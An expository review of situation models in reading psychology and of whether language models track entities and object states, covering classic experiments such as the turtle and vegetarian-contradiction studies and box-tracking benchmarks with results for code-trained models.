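# Do Language Models Build Situation Models, and Does Reliable Instruction Following Depend on Them?

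## What a situation model is and what would count as a language model having one

A situation model is a reader's representation of what a text describes, including who is where, what has happened and what caused what, as distinct from a memory of the words. The idea comes from the psychology of reading. Zwaan and Radvansky recount in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998) that until the early 1980s most cognitive psychologists thought understanding a text meant building a representation of the text itself. Two 1983 books changed their minds, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch. Van Dijk and Kintsch's book introduced the term "situation model," in a passage that the psychologist Gernsbacher quotes. Many researchers still hold that building such a model is the goal of understanding language, according to *What does it mean to understand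 language?* (2025), though it is unsettled which brain systems build it.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, learn by predicting text. It isn't obvious whether this requires them to represent anything beyond the text. To answer that, we need to know what psychologists mean by a "situation model" and what would count as a language model having one.

### Wording, textbase and situation

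Van Dijk and Kintsch distinguished three levels at which a reader represents a text, and Graesser and Zwaan define them. The surface code is the exact wording and syntax, which readers mostly keep only for the clause they are reading. The textbase contains the propositions that the text states, without their wording, plus a few small inferences that connect them, such as who "she" refers to. The situation model represents the people, setting, actions and events, including those that the text only implies.

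A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, which Zwaan and Radvansky describe, distinguishes the textbase from the situation model. Some participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Many later thought they had heard the same sentence with "it" (the log) in place of "them". Participants who heard that the turtles rested beside the log rarely made this mistake. The swap changes the wording and the propositions in the same way in both cases. But a fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, while a fish under turtles beside a log may not, so participants mostly confused the sentences when both described the same situation.

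A reader can also form a correct textbase without a situation model. Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, give the example of a passage about the valves of the heart. Someone who forms a correct textbase can recite the passage and report that it was about valves. But to work out how the heart behaves, the reader has to combine the sentences with knowledge of how the chambers are arranged. Kintsch and Rawson add that the three levels are kinds of information and need not be stored separately. A language model should likewise be able to count as having a situation model without storing it in a separate component.

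A schema represents a stereotyped kind of situation, such as a restaurant visit in general, whereas a situation model represents one particular visit, on one day, with one companion. Readers use schemas to build situation models. A language model trained on a lot of text about restaurants can answer many questions about a restaurant story from the schema alone, and will then appear to have followed the story.

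### Five dimensions, and a fact nobody states

What goes into a situation model? Zwaan, Langston and Graesser proposed an answer in 1995, in *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension*. Their event-indexing model is the theory that readers link events along five dimensions:

- time: when the event happens, relative to other events and to the telling
- space: where it happens
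- protagonist: which people (and, by extension, objects) it involves
- causality: what brought it about and what it brings about
- intentionality: whose goal it serves or obstructs

Here is an invented passage. "Nora went down to the cellar to find the leak. The wooden box on the shelf held a torch and nothing else. She took the torch out and shone it on the pipes. An hour later Sam was mopping the kitchen floor, because one of the pipes had burst."

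| Sentence | Time | Space | Protagonist | Causality | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora goes down | Opening interval | Cellar | Nora | A leak, cause unknown | Nora wants to find the leak |
| The box holds a torch | Same interval | Cellar shelf | No person; box and torch | No link yet | No link yet |
| She takes the torch out | Same interval, a moment on | Cellar | Nora, with the torch | Taking it out lets her light the pipes, and empties the box | Serves Nora's goal |
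| Sam mops | New interval | Kitchen | Sam | The burst pipe explains the mopping | Sam wants a dry floor |

The box is now empty. This isn't stated, but it follows from the second and third sentences together, given that an object taken out of a box is no longer in it. The box is still empty an hour later, while Sam mops in another room. We can't tell from the passage where the torch is by then, so a good situation model would leave its location open.

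Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, use an inference of the same kind (a box that held only a key is empty once the key is removed) to explain entity tracking. Entity tracking means keeping the state of people and objects correct as events change it, where "state" means the set of facts that hold at one point in the text.

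The theory also predicts that readers will find an event easier to fit in the more dimensions it shares with the model they have built so far. Experiments on reading times partly support this. Sam's mopping shares hardly any dimensions, because the time, place, person and goal are all new and only the burst pipe connects it to the cellar. At such a break, a reader might revise the old model piece by piece or abandon it and start another. *Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* discusses whether the behavioural and brain evidence supports separating these two kinds of updating.

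Zwaan and Radvansky acknowledge the theory's gaps. It represents that two events share a time or a cause, but not which came first or which caused the other. It also treats the dimensions as independent, although they aren't. For example, readers of "John fell; he stepped on the banana peel" use the cause to work out the order of events. The five dimensions are therefore best treated as a checklist of what to test, not as a format to expect inside a brain or a network.

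### How a language model reads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads select some of the positions so far and add information from them to the current position (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Further computation then transforms the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests following a single token up through the layers as it gathers information from earlier tokens. The numbers for each token at each layer are the model's activations. The model uses the last token's activations at the last layer to compute the probability of each possible next token.

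A language model's representations of earlier words do not fade with distance. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that a model can draw on its representation of every earlier word in a window of tens of thousands, or even millions, of words. Thamma and Heilbron note in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction* (2025) that human readers lose the exact words almost at once. Unless they reread, they have only their interpretation of the text to rely on.

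In the usual language model design, the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. So when the torch is taken out of the box in the cellar story, the model can't revise its activations for "box" in the second sentence. If it represents the box as empty anywhere, it has to do so at a later token.

The layer at which a model interprets a word matters, as well as the order of the text. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) proposes that some errors arise because the model uses an earlier token to process a later one before it has worked out what the earlier token means in context. Suppose a text makes clear that "bank" means a riverbank, and a question then asks whether someone can use a cash machine at this bank. The model must settle the meaning of "bank" at a lower layer than the one at which it uses the word to process the end of the question. Otherwise it uses the word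 without its context.

A correct answer about earlier text is weaker evidence of a stored representation in a language model than in a person. A person who correctly answers a question about something several pages back, without looking, must have kept some representation of the content. A language model that gives the same answer may have kept one too, or it may have gone back to the relevant sentences when the question arrived and worked out the answer then.

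### A strong standard and a weak one

"Having a situation model" can mean two things. By the strong standard, the language model maintains a representation of the whole situation and updates it while reading, regardless of what it may be asked later. By the weak standard, it only needs to be able to assemble the right facts when a question or task requires them.

The strong standard is close to Zwaan and Radvansky's account of how people understand text. They propose that a reader builds a current model of the clause being read and links it to an integrated model of the text so far, a step they call updating, and that a complete model remains in long-term memory when the text ends.

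Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, turn the contrast into rival hypotheses about texts in which objects move in and out of numbered boxes. If a model builds up the state as it reads, its activations at the end of the text should encode the contents of every box, whichever box the question names. If it doesn't, they should encode only the contents of the box in question, and only after the question has identified it. In the cellar story, the strong standard requires the model to represent the box as empty by the end of the third sentence, while the weak standard allows it to do so only when someone asks.

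The difference may hardly matter for answering questions, but it matters more when nobody asks one. Suppose the third sentence continued "and then she took the torch out of the box". A reader with a standing model already has the conflicting fact available. A system that assembles facts on demand needs something to make it check for a conflict, though the word "box" might be enough.

Human readers do not always meet the strong standard, so the weak standard should not be reserved for machines. Zwaan and Radvansky found no strong evidence that readers spontaneously keep track of space, although readers can do so when asked. Drożdż and Heilbron cite earlier work in which people routinely settle for shallow, "good-enough" interpretations. A language model that fails to represent the whole situation may therefore still match an ordinary reader.

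A language model can also meet either standard partially. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) defines situation modeling as the ability to report basic facts of a described scene, and tests it with prompts such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". This behavioural test applies the weak standard, and the paper describes the larger, well-trained models as having "partially coherent situation models".

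### Situation models and world models

Research on AI agents more often uses the term "world model", which overlaps with "situation model" and causes some confusion. Here, a world model represents how an environment changes in response to actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language-based version that takes the history of an interaction and an agent's next action, and predicts what the agent will observe next. If a situation model represents that the torch is in Nora's hand, a world model could be used to predict what would happen if she let go.

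Not everyone divides the terms this way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes one view on which a world model mainly interprets the present situation and another on which it mainly simulates how the world will change. A world model in the first sense is close to a situation model, so a paper about "world models" may be about situation models.

The two also depend on each other. Updating the state of the box takes some knowledge of how removing something changes a box and of what stays put, such as the shelf. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) assigns knowledge of what stays put to common sense and connects it with the old "frame problem" of specifying what an action does not change. But one can fail without the other. An agent may predict exactly what a delete command does and still run it in the wrong folder because it has lost track of which folder it is in.

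### Three questions, and two kinds of instruction

The question of whether language models need situation models to follow instructions has three parts, and evidence on one part doesn't settle the next.

1. Does the model represent the situation?
2. Does it use that representation in producing its output?
3. Does instruction following fail without it?

A researcher might use a small trained classifier, called a probe, to detect from a model's activations that the box is empty, and then find that this information doesn't affect the model's answers. Or the model might use the information to answer questions about the box, but carry out instructions through a shortcut that doesn't use it.

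*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) shows that even a sensible test needs careful interpretation. It tests models that act step by step in an environment. At a given state, it asks the model for the next action and separately asks closed questions about the facts: whether the last action succeeded, where the agent is, what it is holding, and which subgoals are complete. The paper warns against concluding that a model understood the situation and decided badly when it answers every question correctly but chooses the wrong action. The questions cover only some of the facts, and the model answers them separately from the decision, so its answers do not reveal successive stages of its computation. Even when the answers and the action are all correct, the model may not have understood everything relevant.

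The third question also depends on which instructions one tests. A language model can follow "Answer in three sentences" without a situation model. It has to keep count of its own sentences, but it can comply while being wrong about everything in the story. Proofreading is a similar case in people. Zwaan and Radvansky describe an experiment by Singer and Halldorson in which people read that Terry was unhappy with either his dental health or his dental bill, and phoned the dentist. People reading normally answered "Do dentists require appointments?" faster after the health version, which suggests they had worked out why he phoned. The difference disappeared when people were told to proofread.

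"Put back whatever you moved" is another sort of instruction. To follow it, an agent needs to know which objects it moved itself, where each one started, and where each one is now. The instruction contains none of this information. In a familiar kitchen, a schema may be enough, since milk goes back in the fridge. But if the milk was on the windowsill when the agent picked it up, the schema gives the wrong location, and the agent needs to have kept track of the original one or be able to work it out from the record.

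## How experiments showed that readers track time, entities and causes

Readers can't report how they represent a story, so psychologists infer it from their errors and response times. In many experiments, the researcher writes two texts that match closely in wording but describe different situations, then checks whether people remember them differently or respond to them at different speeds. If the wording can't explain a difference, the reader must have represented something about the situation. The same design works on language models, which could otherwise answer correctly from the wording alone.

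### Mistaking one sentence for another

The best-known example is the turtle experiment, in which people confused sentences that described the same situation. *Sentence memory* (Bransford, Barclay and Franks, 1972) concluded that listeners use sentences to build a description of a situation. The result is less secure than its fame suggests. A replication atlas on the website of FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists only one replication attempt, a Bulgarian study by Rachev in 2025. Rachev found no significant sign that people confused old and new sentences more when both described the same situation. The atlas records the outcome as "uninformative", so the study neither supports nor refutes the original.

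Later experiments give the idea better support. In 1982 Mani and Johnson-Laird gave people descriptions of the layout of four or five objects. In Zwaan and Radvansky's example of the method, if A is behind D, A is left of B, and C is right of B, only one layout is possible. If C is instead right of A, it could be on either side of B. After descriptions that fixed the layout, people tended to "recognise" true statements about it that they had never read. After descriptions that allowed more than one layout, they remembered the exact wording better. If one kind of description were simply easier to remember, it would have scored higher on both measures.

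Radvansky and colleagues found a similar pattern without using stories. People memorised lists of facts such as "The potted palm is in the hotel" and "The pay phone is in the museum". Usually, the more facts people learn about something, the longer they take to recognise any one of them, which psychologists call the fan effect. The fan effect appeared when one object was in several places, but not when several objects were in one place. A palm and a phone in the same museum form one situation, but a palm in a hotel and a palm in a museum are two situations that compete in memory.

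The pattern reversed for places that normally hold one person, such as a phone booth. Several people in one booth caused the slowing, but one person in several places did not. One person buying several things that a drugstore sells caused no slowing, but the slowing returned for things people buy on separate occasions, such as a house and a car. The number of facts per word was the same throughout, so the slowing depended on whether the facts could belong to one situation. Nobody had told participants to sort the facts that way.

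### Objects that stay with the protagonist

Readers also recall an object more quickly when it is still with the protagonist. Glenberg, Meyer and Lindem, in *Mental models contribute to foregrounding during text comprehension*, had people read stories in which, for example, John either put on or took off his sweatshirt before going jogging. Pronouns kept John in focus, and the story never mentioned the sweatshirt again. Two sentences later the word "sweatshirt" appeared, and people had to say whether it had been in the story. They took longer if John had taken the sweatshirt off, even though the word was equally far back in both versions. In another of the experiments, people were also slower to read a later sentence that referred back to the sweatshirt if John had taken it off.

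Relevance may also explain part of the result, because a sweatshirt that John is wearing stays relevant to whatever he does next. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of relevance from that of distance.

Morrow, Bower and colleagues varied distance more directly. People memorised a map of a building and the objects in each room, then read about someone walking through it. Occasionally the names of two objects interrupted the story, and people had to say whether both were in the same room. They answered fastest when the objects were in the character's current room, and more slowly when the objects were in a room the character had just left or had passed through without the text mentioning it. They also answered faster about objects in the library even when the character was only thinking about rearranging it. Bower and Morrow's (1990) review of this work, *Mental models in narrative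 comprehension*, adds that visited and imagined places stay active for several seconds.

These experiments show that readers can track locations in detail when they have studied a map and expect questions about location, but not that people do so when they read a novel. *Global and Incremental Updating of Event Representations in Discourse* (Zacks, Bailey and Kurby, 2018) reviews experiments in which telling readers that they would have to draw a map made them more likely to treat a change of place as the start of a new event. Telling them to focus on the characters changed little, probably because they were already doing that.

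### Shifts of time and place

The event-indexing model predicts more broadly that readers link two events more strongly the more dimensions the events share. *The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* tested this with a verb-clustering task, in which people read a story and then group verbs from it that belong together. Each verb stands for an event, so researchers can check whether people group two verbs more often when their events share more dimensions. In the cellar story, Nora's going down and her taking the torch share a place, a person and a goal, so people should group those two verbs with each other more often than with Sam's mopping. The results strongly supported the model.

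But people sort the verbs after they finish reading, so they might work out the links only then. Reading times show what happens during the story. *Adults' and children's monitoring of story events in the service of comprehension* (Bohn-Gettler, Rapp and colleagues, 2011) used both methods with adults and middle-school children. The adults' reading times reflected shifts in all the dimensions tested, while the children slowed only at causal shifts.

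The effect of time is difficult to isolate from other changes in a story. Anderson, Garrod and Sanford (1983) wrote stories that jumped ahead by either a short or a long interval. In one, about watching a film, the jump was ten minutes or six hours. After the long jump, people took longer to read sentences about characters who belonged to the scene, such as the projectionist. But six hours later the viewer has probably left the cinema, so the place has changed too.

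In 1996, Zwaan compared the effects of "a moment later", "an hour later" and "a day later" in stories. In one about a reception, the event would still be going on an hour later. People recognised words from before the time shift faster after "a moment" than after "an hour" or "a day", and the two longer gaps didn't differ reliably. So a gap in time makes earlier events harder to retrieve from memory even when the scene continues.

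Carreiras and colleagues got a similar result in 1997 by changing little more than a verb's tense. A story mentioned either that Marta works as an economist now or that she did in the past. Up to three sentences later, people recognised the word "economist" faster if it was still her job.

Readers do not always slow down at shifts, however. Bailey and Zacks (2015) found no significant slowing at changes of character or place when people read one sentence at a time and pressed a key for the next. Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana (2025), in *Tracking the Impact of Age and Dimensional Shifts on Situation Model Updating*, translated the same stories into Spanish and tracked the eye movements of 82 Chilean adults, who could look back within a passage. These readers looked longer at sentences with a shift, but those sentences averaged about 97 characters, compared with about 76 for sentences without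 one. Longer sentences take longer to read whatever they describe, so an analysis has to adjust for length before the extra time counts as evidence that readers updated their situation models.

### Causes and goals

The evidence that readers routinely track causes is stronger. Singer and colleagues had people read either that Mark poured a bucket of water on a bonfire or that he placed the bucket by it. In both versions, the bonfire then went out. People answered "Does water extinguish fire?" faster after reading about the pouring. Both versions mention the water and the fire, so those words can't explain the difference. To connect the pouring with the fire going out, readers have to use the fact that water puts out fires, so they still have it in mind when they see the question.

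Working out a cause also helps memory. In several studies in the 1980s, people read pairs of sentences with a strong, a moderate or no causal relation. They read the second sentence fastest when the relation was strong and slowest when there was none, but they remembered the moderately related pairs best. Myers and colleagues argued that readers don't need to infer a link when the relation is strong, and have no basis for inferring one when the sentences are unrelated. Duffy and colleagues then asked people to write a linking sentence for every pair, and the moderately related pairs were no longer remembered best.

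Trabasso and van den Broek extended this to whole stories by drawing a network of causes. They linked two events if the second would not have happened, in the circumstances of the story, without the first. By this test, Nora's wish to find the leak is linked to her going down and to her taking the torch, while the fact that the box is on a shelf has hardly any links. People recall events with more links better, except at very high levels of connection. This is a correlation, and well-connected events are probably also easier to reconstruct from the rest of the story.

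Experiments that change what readers do avoid that problem. Chi and colleagues asked one group of high-school students to explain every process as they read about blood circulation. This group did 10% better on a comprehension task than students who got no special instruction. *Constructing causal stories* reports three experiments, none of them on reading, in which people misremembered what happened in ways that fit their causal account of it.

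Readers track goals much as they track causes. When they read that Betty decided to knit a sweater, they keep that goal available until she achieves it. It then becomes less available, but stays more available than details that aren't part of her plans. When a text leaves the goal out, readers tend to infer it. They infer from "Roger went to the grocery store" that he wanted groceries, but not that he drove there.

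### A sentence that contradicts a distant one

In the contradiction paradigm, researchers compare how people respond to the same sentence when an earlier passage is consistent with it and when it is not. The sentence's length and wording can't explain a difference, so this is a cleaner test than comparing sentences with and without a shift. In the classic version, by Albrecht and O'Brien (1993), people read that Mary was a strict vegetarian and, a few sentences later, that she ordered a cheeseburger and fries. They read about the order more slowly than when nothing earlier conflicted with it. Readers who linked only neighbouring sentences would not have noticed the contradiction.

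To slow down at a contradiction, a reader must still have the earlier fact available and must check the new sentence against it. Wassenburg, Beker and colleagues (2015), in *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, separated these two requirements by varying the distance between the two sentences. In one story, Steve gets either an A or an F on a test and is then very happy. His reaction comes either in the next sentence or after four neutral sentences, for example about how the teacher marked the tests. If readers notice the conflict only when the reaction comes in the next sentence, they can check for consistency but no longer have the grade available after four sentences.

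The participants were 192 children aged 8 to 13. When the conflicting sentences were next to each other, the children read more slowly at contradictions about emotions and causes but not about time or place. When filler text separated the sentences, they slowed only at contradictions about emotions. An earlier study by van der Schoot and colleagues found that children with good comprehension noticed contradictions at both distances, while children with poor comprehension noticed only nearby ones. *Enhancing Memory Access for Less-Skilled Readers* (Smith, 2013) found that adding causal information helped less-skilled readers detect distant contradictions.

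Readers may slow down at the word "cheeseburger" because it brings "vegetarian" back to mind, rather than because they have kept a model of Mary all along. In 1998 O'Brien, Albrecht and colleagues found that readers had trouble with a sentence that fitted a character's current traits but clashed with outdated ones, for example if Mary had since stopped being a vegetarian. That suggests that old facts come back to mind whether or not they still hold. Zwaan and Madden attributed the result to flaws in the texts, and in 2004 they found that the current facts guided readers when the texts were revised.

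Associations between words probably don't fully explain why people read the cheeseburger sentence slowly. Hess, Foss and Carroll found in 1995 that how fast people say the last word of a sentence depends on how well it fits the situation, not only on its associations with earlier words. But the slow reading could happen whether readers maintain a model of the situation throughout or rebuild it when something in the text prompts them to.

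### Revising the model or starting again

According to the event-indexing model, readers update their situation model piece by piece, revising whichever dimension has changed. According to event segmentation theory, which Zacks and colleagues proposed in 2007, readers replace the whole situation model. In this theory, they constantly predict what comes next and keep the current model stable while their predictions succeed. When the predictions start to fail, they perceive an event boundary and build a new model.

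Suppose a story about a football match continues "Lucy strolled onto the field". Readers who update their model piece by piece only add Lucy, while readers who build a new model also have to set up the layout of the field again, though it hasn't changed. To tell the theories apart, researchers therefore need to check what happens to the unchanged dimensions. Gernsbacher's 1990 framework allows for both, with readers adding small changes to the existing model and building a new one when the changes are large.

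Kurby and Zacks (2012), in *Starting from scratch and building brick by brick in comprehension*, asked people to type their thoughts as they read a long story and then to divide the story into events. Coders noted whether each thought mentioned characters, objects, space, time, goals or causes. People mentioned one of these dimensions more when it had just changed, even allowing for whether a new event was beginning, which supports the idea that readers update their model of the story piece by piece. They also mentioned the dimensions more when a new event began, even allowing for what had changed, which supports the idea that readers also update the whole model at that point.

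In *Situation model updating in young and older adults*, Hoeben Mannaert and Dijkstra report that readers mentioned characters, objects, space and time more when these changed. At the start of an event, readers mentioned characters, time, causes and goals more, but not objects or space, so even "wholesale" updating may leave some things out. Typing out their thoughts could also prompt readers to review the situation when they otherwise wouldn't, so it helps that other methods give similar results.

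Zacks and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which people read either coherent paragraphs or paragraphs that mixed sentences from different stories. Activity in parts of the posterior parietal cortex rose at the start of a coherent paragraph and soon fell, but stayed high throughout a scrambled one. This would be expected if these areas help to set up new situation models. Activity in the right superior temporal sulcus and temporal pole rose steadily through coherent paragraphs and hardly at all through scrambled ones, which is consistent with these areas helping to add to an existing model.

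Memory tests also suggest that readers combine piecemeal and wholesale updating. After a change of character or place, younger adults were slower to recognise earlier phrases about both characters and places, but slowest for the kind that had changed. Piecemeal updating alone would have slowed only the changed kind, and wholesale updating alone would have slowed both equally. Older adults' responses fit purely wholesale updating, which Zacks and colleagues suggest might compensate for a weaker working memory. Campos-Rojas and Ibáñez-Orellana measured working memory and found that it was weaker in older adults. But shifts lengthened both age groups' eye fixations by similar amounts, so they found no sign that older readers handle shifts differently.

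In *Construction or updating*, Brich, Papenmeier and colleagues (2024) used picture stories to separate updating a situation model from constructing a new one. They showed 80 students six-picture clips, half of which switched to a different story partway through. In half of the clips, some with a switch and some without, a blank panel replaced the picture just before the point where a switch could occur. If the story continued, people looked longer at the picture after a blank, presumably because they were working out what they had missed. If a new story began, they looked longer still, and the blank made no detectable difference (adjusted p = 0.74). This supports the distinction, because someone starting a new model has no reason to fill a gap in the old one. But the experiment used pictures and abrupt switches between unrelated stories, so it doesn't show how often readers of ordinary prose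 start a new model.

### How much readers leave out

McKoon and Ratcliff objected in 1992 that psychologists credit readers with too much inference. On their "minimalist" view, readers without a special goal infer only what they need to connect neighbouring sentences or what follows from readily available information.

After reading that Norm pounded a nail into a wall, people often recall a hammer that the text never mentioned. Corbett and Dosher showed in 1978 that people add the hammer when recalling the sentence. Earlier researchers had thought that people imagined it while reading. A correct inference made afterward therefore doesn't prove that a person or a language model made it while reading.

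Predictions are similarly fragile. People who read that a businessman didn't notice a banana peel may expect him to slip. But Keefe and McDaniel could detect such predictions only immediately after the sentence, and they were gone one sentence later.

The minimalist view has more difficulty explaining how readers notice distant contradictions and infer causal links between sentences far apart, since the neighbouring sentences already make sense together. Its defenders can reply that a word like "cheeseburger" makes the earlier fact readily available. That reply is partly persuasive, but defenders who make it must accept that readers check new sentences against more than the last one.

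Some newer evidence favours the sceptics. In 2021 Horchak and Garrido had Portuguese speakers read about someone dropping a bowling ball or a balloon on a tomato. The participants then recognised a picture of a smashed tomato faster if they had read about the bowling ball. Hambric, Sides and colleagues did not find this effect in a preregistered English replication, reported in *Representing object state change during sentence comprehension* (2026). They also found no effect when they replaced squashing with slicing, or when they varied how squashable the object was. The effect did appear when the tomato was the subject of the sentence, but not in a follow-up with sentences closer to the original ones.

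This matters for entity tracking because a situation model should contain unstated facts like the state of the tomato. But the test measures how fast people recognise a picture, and someone could know that the tomato is squashed without picturing it. *Situation models in naturalistic comprehension* concluded in 2015 that readers routinely use perceptual and motor representations. Since then, a large multi-laboratory project has failed to replicate a well-known motor effect, in which reading about a movement speeds up a matching movement. A situation model doesn't have to be pictorial, and Zwaan and Radvansky thought it was probably rather abstract.

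Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues raised a more basic problem, that readers sometimes get the stated facts wrong. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna is dressing herself. Many people understand that the baby spat up but still answer that Anna dressed the baby. Ferreira calls such interpretations "good enough", meaning that they are plausible, quick to form and usually sufficient. This mistake about who did what to whom is a failure of binding, the process of linking an entity to its own attribute, place or role rather than another's.

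Performance also depends on the reader. Schneider and Körkel found that third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, against 42% for seventh-graders who didn't. Gernsbacher and colleagues found that people who understood written stories well also tended to understand spoken ones (a correlation of 0.92) and picture stories (0.82), so part of the skill isn't specific to text.

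Human readers follow characters, goals, causes and the current time fairly consistently. They track places and inferred object states much less reliably unless the task or the wording prompts them. A language model therefore falls short of human readers if it forgets what the protagonist is trying to do, but it may be doing no worse than a casual reader if it loses track of where a lamp is.

### What carries over to a language model

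These experiments rely partly on reading time, which has no direct equivalent in a standard language model. The model passes every token through the same layers, so it can't spend longer on a difficult one. Researchers usually substitute surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave a word based on the preceding text. Surprisal rises when a word conflicts with the situation described, but also when the word is rare, so it needs the same matched controls as reading time. Models that write a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before the answer) can spend more tokens on a harder question, but this reflects work on the answer rather than on reading.

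The other is limited working memory. People recognise John's sweatshirt faster while he is wearing it partly because they can't keep everything in the story equally available. A language model doesn't share this limit, so it may represent where objects are without showing any advantage for objects near the protagonist. The lack of a human-like delay is therefore weak evidence against a situation model. A failure to distinguish two situations that people easily tell apart is much stronger evidence.

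| Method | What it measures in people | Counterpart in a language model | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing sentences in a memory test | Whether memory keeps the situation after the wording fades | Whether activations are more alike for two sentences about one situation than for an equally small rewording that changes the situation | Forgetting the wording, which stays in the model's window |
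| Recognising an object near to or far from the protagonist | How available the object is at that point | How well a probe can read the object's place from activations, or the probability of the object's name in a matched continuation | Response time, and competition for limited working memory |
| Verb clustering | Which events readers link | Similarity of activations at the verbs, or the model's own grouping of them | Sorting from memory, unless the researcher removes the story |
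| Reading time at a shift of time or place | The cost of updating | Surprisal at the shift, and how far later activations change | Slowing down, or looking back at earlier sentences |
| Recall of causally connected events | Which events the reader's memory preserves | Which events the model keeps in a summary, and how much deleting one changes its predictions | Gradual loss of the less connected events |
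| Contradiction paradigm | Whether the earlier fact is available and the reader checks against it | Surprisal of the same sentence after consistent and inconsistent passages | The pause at the conflict |
| Typed thoughts and division into events | Which dimensions readers revise, and when | Probes for changed and unchanged dimensions after each clause | Pressure to drop an old model to make room for a new one |

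## Testing whether a model tracks objects through a series of changes

The simplest test is to describe some objects and a series of changes to a language model, then ask what state the objects are in at the end. This works on any model, even one whose developer keeps its activations private. But a model can often answer correctly by copying, guessing or looking up one sentence, in which case the score overstates how well it tracks the objects.

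### A box problem, worked through

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). It describes objects in numbered boxes, and the model has to finish the last sentence, as in this small invented example: "Box 0 contains the key. Box 1 contains the book and the cup. Box 2 contains the apple. Put the watch into Box 2. Remove the cup from Box 1. Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 1. Box 1 contains".

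| After this sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | key | book, cup | apple |
| Put the watch into Box 2 | key | book, cup | apple, watch |
| Remove the cup from Box 1 | key | book | apple, watch |
| Move the apple from Box 2 to Box 1 | key | book, apple | watch |

The right completion is "the book and the apple". The researcher could also have asked about Box 0 or Box 2, and the choice matters because some shortcuts give the right answer for one box but not another.

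| Box in the question | Right answer | Copy the opening description | List everything named alongside the box | Make the same list, but drop anything removed from any box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 0 | key | key (right) | key (right) | key (right) |
| Box 1 | book, apple | book, cup | book, cup, apple | book, apple (right) |
| Box 2 | watch | apple | apple, watch | apple, watch |

Asking about Box 0 doesn't test whether a model tracks changes, because nothing happened to that box. A model that copies the opening description will get Box 1 wrong, but a model that deletes the cup from every box at once will get it right. Only the question about Box 2 rules out all three shortcuts.

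Kim and Schuster's problems each have seven boxes, up to three objects in each box, and twelve random operations. They ask about every box at the start and after each operation, which makes 91 questions per scenario. An answer counts as correct only if it names everything in the box, in any order, and nothing else. They report accuracy separately by how many operations have affected the box. They also score a baseline that picks up to three objects at random from those named in the same clause as the box, which is much harder to beat than picking from every object in the text.

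Kim and Schuster had good reason to separate the scores. In 2021, Li and colleagues used a probe to predict the contents of beakers from a model's activations after instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The probe was right about 75% of the time. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that 62.7% of the beakers still had their original contents. Many others were empty, which can be predicted from the word "drain" without knowing what was in the beaker before. The probe scored 86.8% on these two easy groups and 3.1% on the remaining eighth of the data.

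Kim and Schuster proposed rules for testing whether a model tracks objects. The final states shouldn't be common in ordinary text, like eggs in a bowl, and no single word should reveal the answer. If the prompt includes solved examples, they should share few words with the test questions, and the model shouldn't be able to succeed by putting new names into an old answer.

### Early failures, and the effect of code

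Before a model can track an object, it has to represent that the object exists. Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested this in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, using sentences such as "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat". The next sentence can describe the dog, but it would be odd for it to describe "the cat", since there isn't one. They checked whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave a higher probability to the continuation about the dog.

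As a control, each item comes in four versions, which swap the two nouns and the order of the two clauses while keeping the words the same. A model that simply prefers dogs to cats will be right on only some of them. The smallest GPT-2 preferred the same continuation in all four versions 52.3% of the time. GPT-3 did so only 7% of the time, but it was still much less consistent than its accuracy on single items suggested. Human participants chose the expected continuation almost every time. When writing freely, GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 each referred to something nonexistent in more than 20% of continuations. For example, after reading that Chris had failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 described the bag.

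On the box task, Kim and Schuster found that the original GPT-3 mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 did better, although its accuracy fell as operations accumulated. It still gave many correct answers after six or seven changes to the same box. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when the solved examples in the prompt used different objects and phrasing from the test questions, so it wasn't just copying a pattern.

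Unlike the GPT-3 models, all the GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of code, which may explain why they did better. Human feedback probably wasn't the explanation, because one GPT-3.5 model trained without it still beat the GPT-3 models. Kim and Schuster suggested that code teaches a model to keep track of variables. But OpenAI had published too little about the models to rule out other differences between them.

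Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, therefore compared open models with versions of the same models that had received further training on code. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Operations affecting the box | Random baseline | Llama 2 70B | Code Llama 70B | DeepSeek 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 7B |
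|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 71.8 | 97.2 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 71.9 | 76.6 | 8.4 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 43.7 | 54.2 | 7.3 | 33.6 |
| 3 | 11.9 | 31.2 | 47.3 | 4.6 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 21.9 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 19.1 |

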